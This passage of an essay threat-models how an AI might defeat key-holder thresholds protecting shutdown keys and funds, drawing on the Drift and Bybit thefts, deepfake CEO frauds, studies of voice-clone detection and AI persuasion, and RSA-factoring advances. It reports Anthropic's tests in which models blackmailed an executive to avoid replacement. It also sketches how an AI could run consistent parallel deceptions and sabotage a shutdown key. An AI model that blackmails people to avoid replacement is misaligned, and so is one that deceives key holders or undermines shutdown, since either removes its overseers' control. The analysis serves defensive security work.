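- On 1 April, Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal. About a minute later, the attackers submitted the transactions that the members had already signed.

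The attackers took over the exchange with two transactions. The first proposed a transfer of administrative control and added one approval, and the second added the other approval and carried out the transfer. The attackers then made Drift accept CarbonVote as collateral, set its price and loosened the limits on withdrawals. They deposited the token and withdrew real assets in 31 transactions over about 12 minutes. An analysis quoted by The Hacker News found that the main vaults were empty within ten seconds.

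Early reports put the loss at about $285 million, and Drift later raised the figure to about $295 million. Drift found no evidence that anyone had stolen the backup phrases that could be used to rebuild the members' keys, and blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals". BlockSec thinks the attackers used phishing or misleading signing requests. Drift (2026) says the security firm Mandiant attributed the theft to a North Korean group. The FBI had also blamed North Korean hackers for the Bybit theft.

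Changing the council failed to end the danger because the attackers could still deceive the members. The change should have worked like a share refresh, which makes stolen shares useless. BlockSec suggests it may even have helped the attackers, because people expect unusual administrative requests when a council is changing.

The most important missing safeguard was a timelock, a compulsory delay between approving a change and carrying it out. BlockSec found that the council had none, so two approvals took effect immediately. Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* says the old council had a delay, which the move on 27 March removed. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told The Hacker News that the move eliminated Drift's last line of defence. The move also cancelled the attackers' first set of approvals, but if it removed the delay, it made their second set much more dangerous.

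A delay has to be long enough for someone to notice and react. Drift paused the exchange at 18:31 UTC, almost two and a half hours after the takeover, according to its *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026). A one-hour delay might therefore not have been enough, especially since a pending change of administrator is much harder to notice than an emptied vault. A 24-hour delay would probably have worked if the members had received an alert about the change.

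### Would more signers have helped?

Raising the threshold would have done little to protect Bybit. A fourth or fifth signer would have used the same altered website and seen the same routine transfer, which makes this a common-cause failure. Extra signers would have helped only if at least one of them had checked the transaction in a different way.

Drift's attackers instead collected signatures from individual members and kept them until they had enough. A higher threshold would have forced them to deceive more people, and an expiry time on signatures would have left them less time to do it.

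The next table extends the earlier example, in which an attacker makes ten attempts on each of five holders and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. It shows the attacker's chance of getting enough false approvals when approvals last and when they expire after each round of attempts.

| Approvals needed | Approvals never expire | Approvals expire after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 95% | 57% |
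| 3 of 5 | 77% | 8% |
| 4 of 5 | 43% | 0.5% |

Expiry alone doesn't protect a 2-of-5 rule, because an attacker who keeps trying has a good chance of deceiving two people in the same round. Raising the threshold to three without expiry doesn't help much either. Doing both cuts the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 8%.

As before, the figures are based on the assumption that attempts are independent. But a false request connected to the change of council might have deceived several members on the same day, whether or not their approvals expired.

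### Data that signers can read

The most obvious remedy for blind signing is a device that explains each transaction in plain language. Such a device protects a signer even if an attacker controls the website and the laptop, as long as the device is sound. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues for a standard under which developers publish a description of their contract's functions, and wallets use it to turn the raw data into readable text.

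The Bybit theft shows how a translation can still mislead. The attackers named their function "transfer" and set the amount to zero, so a device that translated only those instructions might have shown a harmless transfer of no tokens. To protect the signer, it would also have needed to warn that the wallet was about to run unknown code as its own. Devices should therefore warn prominently, or refuse to sign, when they have no trusted description of a contract.

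A readable screen might have helped more at Drift. A message such as "give this address control of the exchange" is hard to mistake for routine business. But the address would still be a string of characters, and a member who had just taken part in a change of council might have expected a transfer of control. The screen would also have needed to show that the approval would never expire.

BlockSec still describes support for readable signing as limited, and says that a Safe transaction often appears on a hardware wallet as a long string of code. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a company with simple needs could avoid this problem by using a simpler wallet contract. Bybit mostly needed to move ether and tokens between its own accounts, and a contract that did only this could have produced messages that a device can display in full.

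### A second program from another source

Signers who can't read the data can still check whether it matches the transaction they intended. They enter that transaction into a second program, which computes its hash, a 64-character fingerprint of the data. They compare this hash with the one shown on the hardware wallet.

Trail of Bits recommends running the second program on a separate, secure computer and comparing every character of the hashes. This would very probably have exposed the Bybit attack, because the genuine transfer and the false transaction had different hashes. Only one of the three signers needed to notice and raise the alarm. If each signer had independently skipped the check 70% of the time, all three would have skipped it about 34% of the time.

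Separate computers for signing would not have been enough without this comparison, because the altered code came from Safe's website and a clean computer would have loaded it too. Trail of Bits suspected that Bybit's signers used ordinary workstations, though it acknowledged judging from outside.

The second program also has to get the transaction from a source other than the wallet provider's server. Otherwise, an attacker who controls that server can give both programs the same false transaction. The hashes would then match, and the signer would have to spot the problem by reading the decoded instructions.

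People may not keep checking what they sign. Rivas and colleagues consider blind signing so likely that designers should plan for it, and Trail of Bits calls it unrealistic to expect most users to compare signatures on several devices. An exchange with a billion dollars in one wallet can reasonably ask its signers to take more care than an ordinary user would. It could assign one employee to check, or have signers read the hash aloud as words, as in the internet's root-key ceremonies.

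Comparing hashes wouldn't help a Drift member who had accepted a false request as genuine, because the request and the signed data would match. That member needed to check through a separate channel, such as by calling another council member on a known number to ask who had proposed the change and why. The call would work only if the colleague hadn't been told the same lie.

Rivas and colleagues found that Safe's server now automatically rejects a proposed transaction if the signature doesn't match the data. This blocks the exact trick used against Bybit, in which the altered code attached a signature for one transaction to another. It doesn't stop an attacker who controls the website from storing the false transaction with its correct signature and changing what the page displays.

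Both remedies also depend on a person reviewing each transaction, so neither helps if false instructions never reach a person. On 29 October 2026, attackers took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). TRM Labs concluded that the attackers had compromised the system that authorises transactions and used it to issue their own instructions.

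### Limits on what signers can approve

A wallet can also reject certain transactions however many people sign them. Trail of Bits suggests restricting where a wallet may send money and preventing it from running outside code as its own. Either rule, built into the wallet's contract, could have stopped the Bybit attack by rejecting the transaction that the deceived signers approved.

This is probably the strongest of the remedies for a wallet with a narrow purpose, because it works even when every signer is careless. But it has to be part of the contract. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against the company's policies. The Bybit attackers sent the signed transaction to the blockchain themselves, so they could have bypassed such a service unless the contract required its approval.

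Limits make a wallet less flexible. If a reserve wallet can pay only one other account and thieves take over that account, the company can't quickly move the reserve somewhere safe. Someone therefore needs the power to change the limits, and an attacker will try to get that power instead.

Drift limited withdrawals, but the same two approvals that gave the attackers administrative control also let them loosen those limits. Changing a limit should require more approvals than an ordinary transaction, and should take effect only after a delay in which other people can object. Otherwise, an attacker who can deceive enough signers to make a payment can deceive the same signers into removing the limit first.

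Drift has made its relaunch conditional on several such changes. It plans to put timelocks on critical administrative actions and send alerts about suspicious proposals before they take effect. Signers will have to use dedicated devices and check each transaction outside the main signing interface. Drift also plans to reveal signers' identities only to people who need to know them, which should make it harder for a fake trading firm to identify and befriend them. As of early June 2026, Drift had not yet relaunched, so no attacker had tested these measures.

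Alerts could have been particularly useful at Drift because the preparations left public traces. Durable nonce accounts linked to council members appeared on the blockchain nine days before the theft, and a program that watched for new ones could have prompted Drift to ask the members what they had signed.

### Approvals that expire

If Drift's members had used ordinary Solana transactions, each false approval would have expired after about 90 seconds, so the attackers could not have collected approvals on 23 March for possible use in April.

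Expiry would probably have made little difference at Bybit, because the signers were already approving a single transaction together. Like share refresh, it would also be weak against an AI that approached every holder at once.

How long an approval should stay valid depends on how the signers work. Ninety seconds may be too short for someone who has to fetch a device from a safe and compare hashes on another computer, and a rushed signer is less likely to check carefully. An approval that lasts a day would give honest signers enough time while still blocking an attacker who needs weeks. Signers should also be able to cancel an approval, in case they realise an hour later that they made a mistake.

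Drift plans to disable durable nonces for all its signers. Solana's developers have proposed removing the feature from the whole network (Brooks, 2026, *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*). Under the proposal, SIMD-0723, every transaction would have to refer to a recent block. The change would take effect no earlier than 5 May 2027, and only after a replacement is available, because exchanges and companies that store cryptocurrency for customers use durable nonces to sign offline.

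Brooks describes options for the replacement that would move control of long-lasting approvals into separate programs on the blockchain and make each application responsible for letting signers cancel them. A careless developer could then reintroduce approvals that last indefinitely, and signers would have to know which applications let them cancel.

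## Can an AI impersonate, persuade or blackmail several people at once?

Drift's attackers kept up a false identity for about six months. Software that imitates faces and voices makes such a deception easier, and it can also create other fake people to vouch for the first.

### A meeting full of fakes

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police later said everyone else on the call was fake.

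The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts, according to The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m* (2024). Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reports that the fraud was discovered when the employee checked with head office, and that a week passed between the first contact and the company's investigation. Arup told Prakash that nobody had broken into its internal systems.

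All the faces on the call came from the same source, so five of them were no better as evidence than one. The extra faces were there to remove doubt, because a whole group of colleagues seemed less likely to be impostors than a single caller claiming to be the finance chief. A senior police officer believed the fraudsters had prepared the video beforehand by adding false voices to downloaded footage. If so, an unexpected question might have exposed them.

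### A forged second opinion

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment that describes a more interactive version of the same trick. It accuses three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, of taking about $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. They are awaiting extradition from Spain and the UK, and no court has tried the charges. Sheetrit's lawyers deny them (Heaton, 2026, *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*).

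The alleged method began with an email to someone in a company's accounts department that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. In a phone or video call that followed, AI imitated the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The false executive then referred the employee to a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and told the employee where to send the money, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

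A careful employee might well have treated the lawyer as an independent check. Brinsa, who quotes the indictment in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, says the group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so looking up the name would have confirmed that the lawyer existed but not that the caller was that lawyer.

The group also tried to stop victims from consulting anyone else. Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call". *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes it as designed to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. According to Brinsa, if an employee asked whether any colleague had signed the confidentiality agreement, the lawyer in the script was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. An employee who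 then spoke to a colleague would have felt disloyal.

One impersonation attempt failed because a second group of people had to act. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment, according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026). The indictment doesn't include the reason the department stepped in, so it's unclear which check worked. But the impostors had told their story only to the employee who approved the payment, not to the people who could still stop it.

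The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) makes the technology sound more capable than the alleged facts require. In both frauds, people chose the victims and directed the AI, which supplied voices and faces. Prosecutors allege that Soall mostly played the lawyers himself.

The alleged success rate was also low. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six losses totaling about $32 million, an average of $5.3 million. If that average is typical, the $129 million came from about 24 companies, roughly 1% or less of the thousands that the group allegedly targeted. The rate would be higher if prosecutors listed only the largest losses.

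A fraudster who can choose among thousands of companies can tolerate 99 failures for every success, but an attacker who must deceive any three of five specific holders can't. If each holder had an independent 1% chance of being deceived, the attacker's chance of success would be about 1 in 100,000. To defeat a threshold, an AI would have to be much more convincing than these impostors apparently were, or find one story that works on all the holders.

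### Imitating a requester and imitating a holder

In both frauds, the attackers impersonated the people making a request, and an employee with real authority carried it out. An attacker could instead impersonate a holder to the rest of the system.

Imitating a holder doesn't reveal their share of the secret, and it can't replace a smart card that a hardware security module requires. But it can completely defeat a system in which people count the approvals. Suppose a clerk releases money after any three of five directors agree on a video call. An attacker who can imitate three directors has to deceive only the clerk, so the 3-of-5 rule protects the money no better than the clerk's judgement alone.

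Systems that normally rely on mathematical checks often depend on people's judgment when something goes wrong. If a holder loses a card and calls the office for a replacement, someone has to decide whether the caller is really the holder. An attacker can therefore try to get a card by posing as the holder, without ever contacting them. In 2023, attackers reportedly got into the systems of MGM Resorts, a casino company, after phoning its help desk and posing as an employee.

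Impersonating holders to one another may be even more useful. If a director receives an odd request and phones a colleague to check, an AI that controls the phone system could answer in the colleague's voice. The call would then make the director more confident in the false request.

### How well people detect fakes

Researchers usually test detection by playing people real and fake recordings and asking which is which. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone 220 people's voices from two recordings of each person. The 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with 50% for random guessing.

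Someone who answers the phone usually wants to know whether the caller is a particular person. Barrington and colleagues tested how well people can judge this by playing two clips to another 304 listeners and asking whether the same person was speaking. The listeners didn't know that some voices were artificial. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. The median listener made the same mistake with two real people who had similar voices 11% of the time.

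These listeners had never met the speakers. A holder might know a colleague's voice well, but that may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases.

Having five listeners instead of one doesn't solve the problem, because people also mistake real voices for fakes. If five holders judged voices independently, with the accuracy Barrington and colleagues measured, at least one would call a cloned voice fake 99% of the time, but at least one would also call a genuine voice fake 86% of the time. If the group refused only when at least three of the five were suspicious, it would refuse about 70% of cloned callers and 20% of genuine ones. The judgements probably wouldn't be independent, because an unusually good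 clone would be more likely to fool all five.

Distrust of real voices seems to be growing. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) analysed an online game in which 1,768 people judged recordings, including fakes from 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of fakes, almost the same as in a similar study in 2021, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, and players identified only 61.3% of them. The players were volunteers and could replay clips freely, so a busy employee might do worse. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice software.

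*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment, which used scripts from scam calls. The 22 participants were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. But the experiment used only 16 clips, from two artificial voices and two human speakers, so the result may depend on the particular voices. Neither artificial voice imitated a real person.

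Artificial voices may even suit someone posing as a boss. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners rated artificial voices as more dominant than human ones, and some as more trustworthy.

Fake videos are also hard to spot. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos from each of two collections, half of them fake. Participants were right 63.3% of the time with one collection and 59.5% with the other. The researchers told them after each answer whether the video was real, but when participants later saw the same videos again, their accuracy rose only to about 68% for both collections. Their confidence was about 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

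How well people detect AI-generated faces in still pictures depends heavily on the software that made them. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on images from five generators. Before training, average accuracy on single images ranged from 56.5% to 89.4%, and images from the newest generators were not the hardest to detect. The pictures showed invented people, so participants couldn't compare them with anyone they knew.

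Training helped in most conditions, and its effects lasted at least five months. It worked best when people learned the typical flaws of the generator they were about to face. This training raised accuracy on single GPT-5 images from 82.0% to 93.9%, while general training made almost no difference on the same task. But an attacker can choose a generator that staff haven't studied. The evidence that training helps with voices is weaker. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but didn't help them tell which voices were real.

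Software detects artificial speech better than people do, but it isn't a complete defence. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time overall and about 84% of the time on two of the newer kinds of artificial speech. Even at 94.5% accuracy, if one call in 1,000 is fake, fewer than 2% of the detector's alarms will be about real attacks. Staff who get dozens of false alarms for each real one will probably start to ignore them. Detectors also tend to do badly on speech from systems they weren't trained on.

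Most of these tests used short recordings, and Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips more accurately. A holder on a live call can also ask about something only the real colleague would know. But the test participants knew that some recordings were fake and had nothing to distract them, whereas the employees in the New York indictment thought they were helping to close a deal.

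### Can a machine talk a holder round?

An AI that gives its true identity and purpose has to persuade the holder that cooperating is right, and detecting fake voices won't stop it. The best experiments on this kind of persuasion are mostly about political opinions.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Conversations moved opinions at least about 40% more than a written message from the same model.

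The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. If this also applies to holders, an AI wouldn't need to know much about each of them and could give all five the same argument, packed with factual claims, some of them false.

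In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues arranged short online debates in which 900 people in the United States faced either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. This suggests that tailoring matters more than Hackenburg and colleagues found, but the sample was much smaller and the margin of error was wide.

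Neither experiment asked people to do anything. Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a cash incentive, tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Quiz takers followed the AI about 68% of the time and the humans about 60%. When the persuader pushed a wrong answer, they followed the AI about 46% of the time and the humans about 35%.

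A threshold can magnify a difference of that size. If each of five holders independently had a 35% chance of giving in, the chance that at least three did would be about 24%. If each had a 46% chance, it would be about 43%.

Real holders are unlikely to give in at these rates. Participants lost nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and only a small bonus by answering a quiz question wrong. None of them was a trained holder who could lose a career over the decision, and nobody asked them to break a rule they had agreed to follow. A shift of 16 points on an opinion scale therefore doesn't tell us how likely someone is to give up a share. The experiments could also underestimate the danger, because they used short conversations with models that are now old. An AI that works with a holder every day could build trust over months.

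Targeted phishing tests whether people will take a real, though small, action, which is clicking a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers. An AI system searched the web for information about each target and wrote a personal message. About 54% of recipients clicked its link, the same rate as for messages by human experts. The rate for ordinary spam was 12%. With about 25 people in each group, the margins of error are large. In a later test on 108 older volunteers, about 11% clicked a link in an AI-written email.

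The AI matched the experts without their labour, which is probably the more important result. An expert who spends half an hour on each target has to choose targets carefully, while an AI can research every holder, and their relatives and assistants too. But clicking on a bad link is only the start of an attack. It may infect the holder's laptop, which does little damage if the share is on a card in a safe.

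### Blackmail in invented companies

In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a report on tests of 16 models from several developers. In one test, a model managed email for an invented company. The emails it read showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers didn't tell it to threaten anyone.

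Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In one comparison, explicit instructions not to harm people or use personal information as leverage reduced the rate from 96% to 37%.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The inbox contained little except the two facts needed for blackmail, and the model had few gentler ways to avoid replacement. A model trained on fiction might simply have completed the plot that the emails suggested. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's choice was artificial and that the important facts were unusually concentrated, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

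In a version where Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction, but the runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

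Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards don't resort to blackmail in this test. This is an improvement, but the test was well known by then, and a model that detects it may behave better than it would elsewhere. The result also covers only one developer's models, and an attacker could use another model or remove a model's safeguards.

People can also direct an AI to make threats. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The model helped to analyse the stolen files, suggest how much to demand and write a separate ransom note for each victim, work that would once have occupied a small team.

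The invented executive was the only target, but to defeat a 3-of-5 threshold by blackmail, an AI needs something damaging on at least three holders. If each holder independently has a 30% chance of having a secret that they would break the rules to protect, the chance that at least three do is about 16%. That chance rises to 30% if the secret is one they all share, such as a safety report that the whole board agreed to hide. An AI that manages the holders' messages has an advantage, because company email is a good place to look for both kinds of secret.

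### What parallel conversations add

To call five holders at once, a human gang would need five skilled callers who kept one another informed, whereas an AI can immediately use what it learns in one conversation to improve the others. If the first holder asks for an invoice number, the AI can give it to the other four before they ask.

An AI's ability to keep its story consistent is probably a bigger advantage than its speed. Holders who compare notes can expose a liar who told them different things, but an AI that remembers every conversation can give each holder a version that fits the others, including real details about what a colleague said that morning. It could also tell each of three holders that the other two have already approved. Each would then see their own approval as a formality, and might check less carefully than if they expected to go first.

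An AI could also be more patient than a human gang, which has to pay its members during the months it takes to build trust. The AI could maintain hundreds of friendly professional relationships at little cost and wait to make a request until a reorganisation or a holiday made it seem normal.

Telling every holder the same false story is riskier in one respect than telling separate lies, because if one holder discovers that the deal doesn't exist, the deception fails in all five conversations. Holders who sit in the same office can also meet without the AI's knowledge. The "Lawyer Call" script was meant to prevent such conversations.

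### The chance that someone reports it

If each holder independently reports an approach with probability r, the chance that nobody reports any of m approaches is (1 − r)ᵐ.

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* offers a rough guide to r. In simulated phishing exercises, 20% of users reported the message, as did 11% of those who had clicked on it. Specially trained holders might report more often, but a message written for one person might arouse less suspicion. The next table shows the chance that an attacker goes unreported.

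| Chance that a holder reports an approach | 3 approaches | 5 approaches | 10 approaches | 20 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Reporting is the most effective defence against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, each approach to one of five holders has a 10% chance of success, and that the holder has a 20% chance of reporting it. If the first report stops the attack, the chance of winning over at least three holders in one round falls from 0.86% to about 0.5%. Over ten rounds it falls from 77% to about 3%, and planning more rounds barely improves the attacker's chances.

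An AI therefore can't count on the full benefit of both many attempts and secrecy. But if holders suspected so little that they reported only 2% of approaches, and the chance of success stayed at 10%, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed about 57% of the time. The reporting rate could be that low if the AI spent months in harmless conversation before its first request, because holders would have nothing to report until then.

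Reports are correlated, just as successes are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a false story is so good that nobody reports it, and otherwise each holder has a 40% chance of reporting it. The average reporting rate is still 20%, but the chance that five approaches all go unreported is 54%, compared with 33% if holders reported independently at that rate. With 20 approaches, it is 50% instead of 1.2%.

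A report also has to arrive in time. In Verizon's exercises, the typical user who fell for a phishing email took less than a minute to click and enter their details. If five holders can approve a request on their phones, three might do so before a fourth has finished reporting it to the security team. A report made the next morning is early enough if the holders have to travel to a ceremony.

The other holders also have to believe the warning. Müller and Choong's players took real speech for fake more than a third of the time, so a director who phones four colleagues to warn them may sound like an impostor to at least one. An AI could make this more likely by warning everyone beforehand that criminals were imitating that director. Unless the holders can check the warnings in some way the AI can't interfere with, they would have two conflicting warnings and no good reason to trust either.

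## Could an AI get what the secret protects without the holders?

An attacker that fears one of the holders will raise the alarm may prefer to avoid them all. It could try to guess the secret, calculate it from public information, exploit a fault in the equipment, or make the secret unnecessary.

### Guessing

How well a secret resists guessing depends on how many values it could have and how fast an attacker can test them. A lock that counts wrong attempts might allow ten guesses. A stolen encrypted file has no counter, so the table also shows how long an attacker would need at a trillion guesses a second. The figures assume every value is equally likely.

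| Secret | Possible values | Chance of success in ten guesses | Time to try every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood street, in a town with 2,000 streets | 2,000 | 1 in 200 | Under a second |
| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Under a second |
| Common word, two digits and a symbol | About 10 million | 1 in a million | Under a second |
| Eight random characters | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 600 trillion | Under two hours |
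| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁷ | About 10¹⁹ years |

People rarely choose codes and passwords at random, so the attacker's real odds are often much better. A four-digit code based on a birthday has only 366 possibilities, and an AI that has read the person's messages may need only one guess. The limit on attempts is the main protection for a weak secret, and it fails if the attacker can copy the data and test guesses elsewhere.

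If 20 relatives, neighbours and school friends remember the street where a director grew up, any one of them can reveal it. The fact therefore has a 1-of-20 threshold, and most of the 20 don't know they are holding part of a secret's protection. An old photograph or the name of a school could also narrow the possibilities to a few streets. Intelligence helps an attacker here because it can draw inferences from such clues instead of guessing.

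Neither intelligence nor computing power helps much against a random 128-bit key. A billion computers, each testing a trillion keys a second, would take about 11 billion years to try them all. A large quantum computer could in theory find the key in about 2⁶⁴ steps, but it would have to do most of them one after another. A 256-bit key removes that concern. Of the secrets in the table, only the random key depends on its holders, and only if the encryption method has no flaw that lets an attacker skip the search.

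### Calculating a private key

Unlike a random encryption key, the private key behind a digital signature can in principle be calculated from its matching public key. In the running example, anyone can work back from the public key, 30, to the private key, 13, without approaching any of the five holders. Shamir's proof still holds, but the attacker doesn't need the shares. Real keys are safe only as long as nobody finds a fast enough way to do this calculation.

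RSA, one of the most widely used kinds of public key, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Researchers measure their progress by factoring published challenge numbers. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), factoring that year's record number, which was 829 bits long, took about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

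That record was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, factored an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored* estimates that a key of this size is about as strong as a random 74-bit key. Scientific American first reported that Lu seemed not to have used AI, although accounts conflicted, and later reports credited Devin with helping. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

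*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That equals about 1,100 chips running continuously for the ten days. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough.

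The site estimates that a 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number. At the speed of Weis's run, that would take about a trillion GPU-years, or 10,000 years on 100 million chips. By the same formula, a 1024-bit key is only about 30 times harder than the 896-bit number and would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 chips if the work divided evenly among them. That is within reach of a large technology company, a government or an AI that controlled a data centre. The DNS root key has 2048 bits, so these records don't give anyone a way around its ceremonies.

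Better methods could change these estimates, and some attacks don't require the key at all. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes a technique that is practical against 1024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer ones in some uses. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to forge signatures under 1024-bit keys and to factor those keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Raising the threshold or destroying every share doesn't stop an attacker who can forge signatures without the key.

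### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each announced that its own researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the flaws are mathematical, fixing software bugs won't remove them. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

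Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the algorithms in the advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. He names P-256 and Ed25519 among the suspects, and the FROST specification includes versions for both. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already recommended the larger curves and RSA keys that the new advice allows, so the list would look much the same with or without a new attack. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing on the discovery and told people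 to assume that it concerns both RSA and elliptic curves.

Splitting a key offers almost no protection against a flaw of this kind. An attacker who could calculate private keys from public ones would have to do so three times to defeat a 3-of-5 multisig wallet, but only once to defeat a 3-of-5 threshold signature scheme, which has a single public key.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the technology chief of Britain's cyber agency called the discovery new and valid but didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. That assessment is less reassuring about a hostile AI, because the discoveries came from tests of AI models, and an AI with similar abilities might find the same weaknesses on its own.

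An attacker can also save encrypted files now and wait for a better way to decrypt them. The NSA warns, in an announcement quoted by Tsai, that adversaries are already doing this. Refreshing the shares or changing the key won't protect a file the attacker has already copied, so the holders' refusal may only delay the attacker from opening it.

### Faulty software and leaky chips

A sound scheme can fail because of flaws in the software that carries it out. A private key, for example, is only as hard to guess as the random numbers used to generate it. *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (Ryan, 2026) describes keys that contained long, regular runs of zeros. One source was a bug in old versions of the file-transfer program CompleteFTP. The researchers recovered 603 RSA private keys without needing to contact any of the owners.

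In August 2023, the security companies Fireblocks and Verichains separately disclosed serious flaws in threshold-signing software that many cryptocurrency companies used. Some programs left out or weakened checks that stop a dishonest holder from sending specially chosen numbers. A single dishonest holder could then learn the others' shares during what looked like ordinary signing, which turned a 3-of-5 rule into a 1-of-5 rule. Coinbase and Zengo were among the companies that repaired their software.

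Another flaw, which Trail of Bits disclosed in February 2024, let a dishonest holder secretly raise the threshold. During distributed key generation, each holder contributes a random curve. For a threshold of three, the curves should be parabolas, but some programs also accepted more complicated ones. If one holder contributed a curve that takes six points to determine, a group of five could never use its joint key. Programs can prevent this by counting the numbers each holder publishes and rejecting any contribution with too many. The flaw could help an AI make a shutdown key fail when people first tried to use it, though it wouldn't help a thief.

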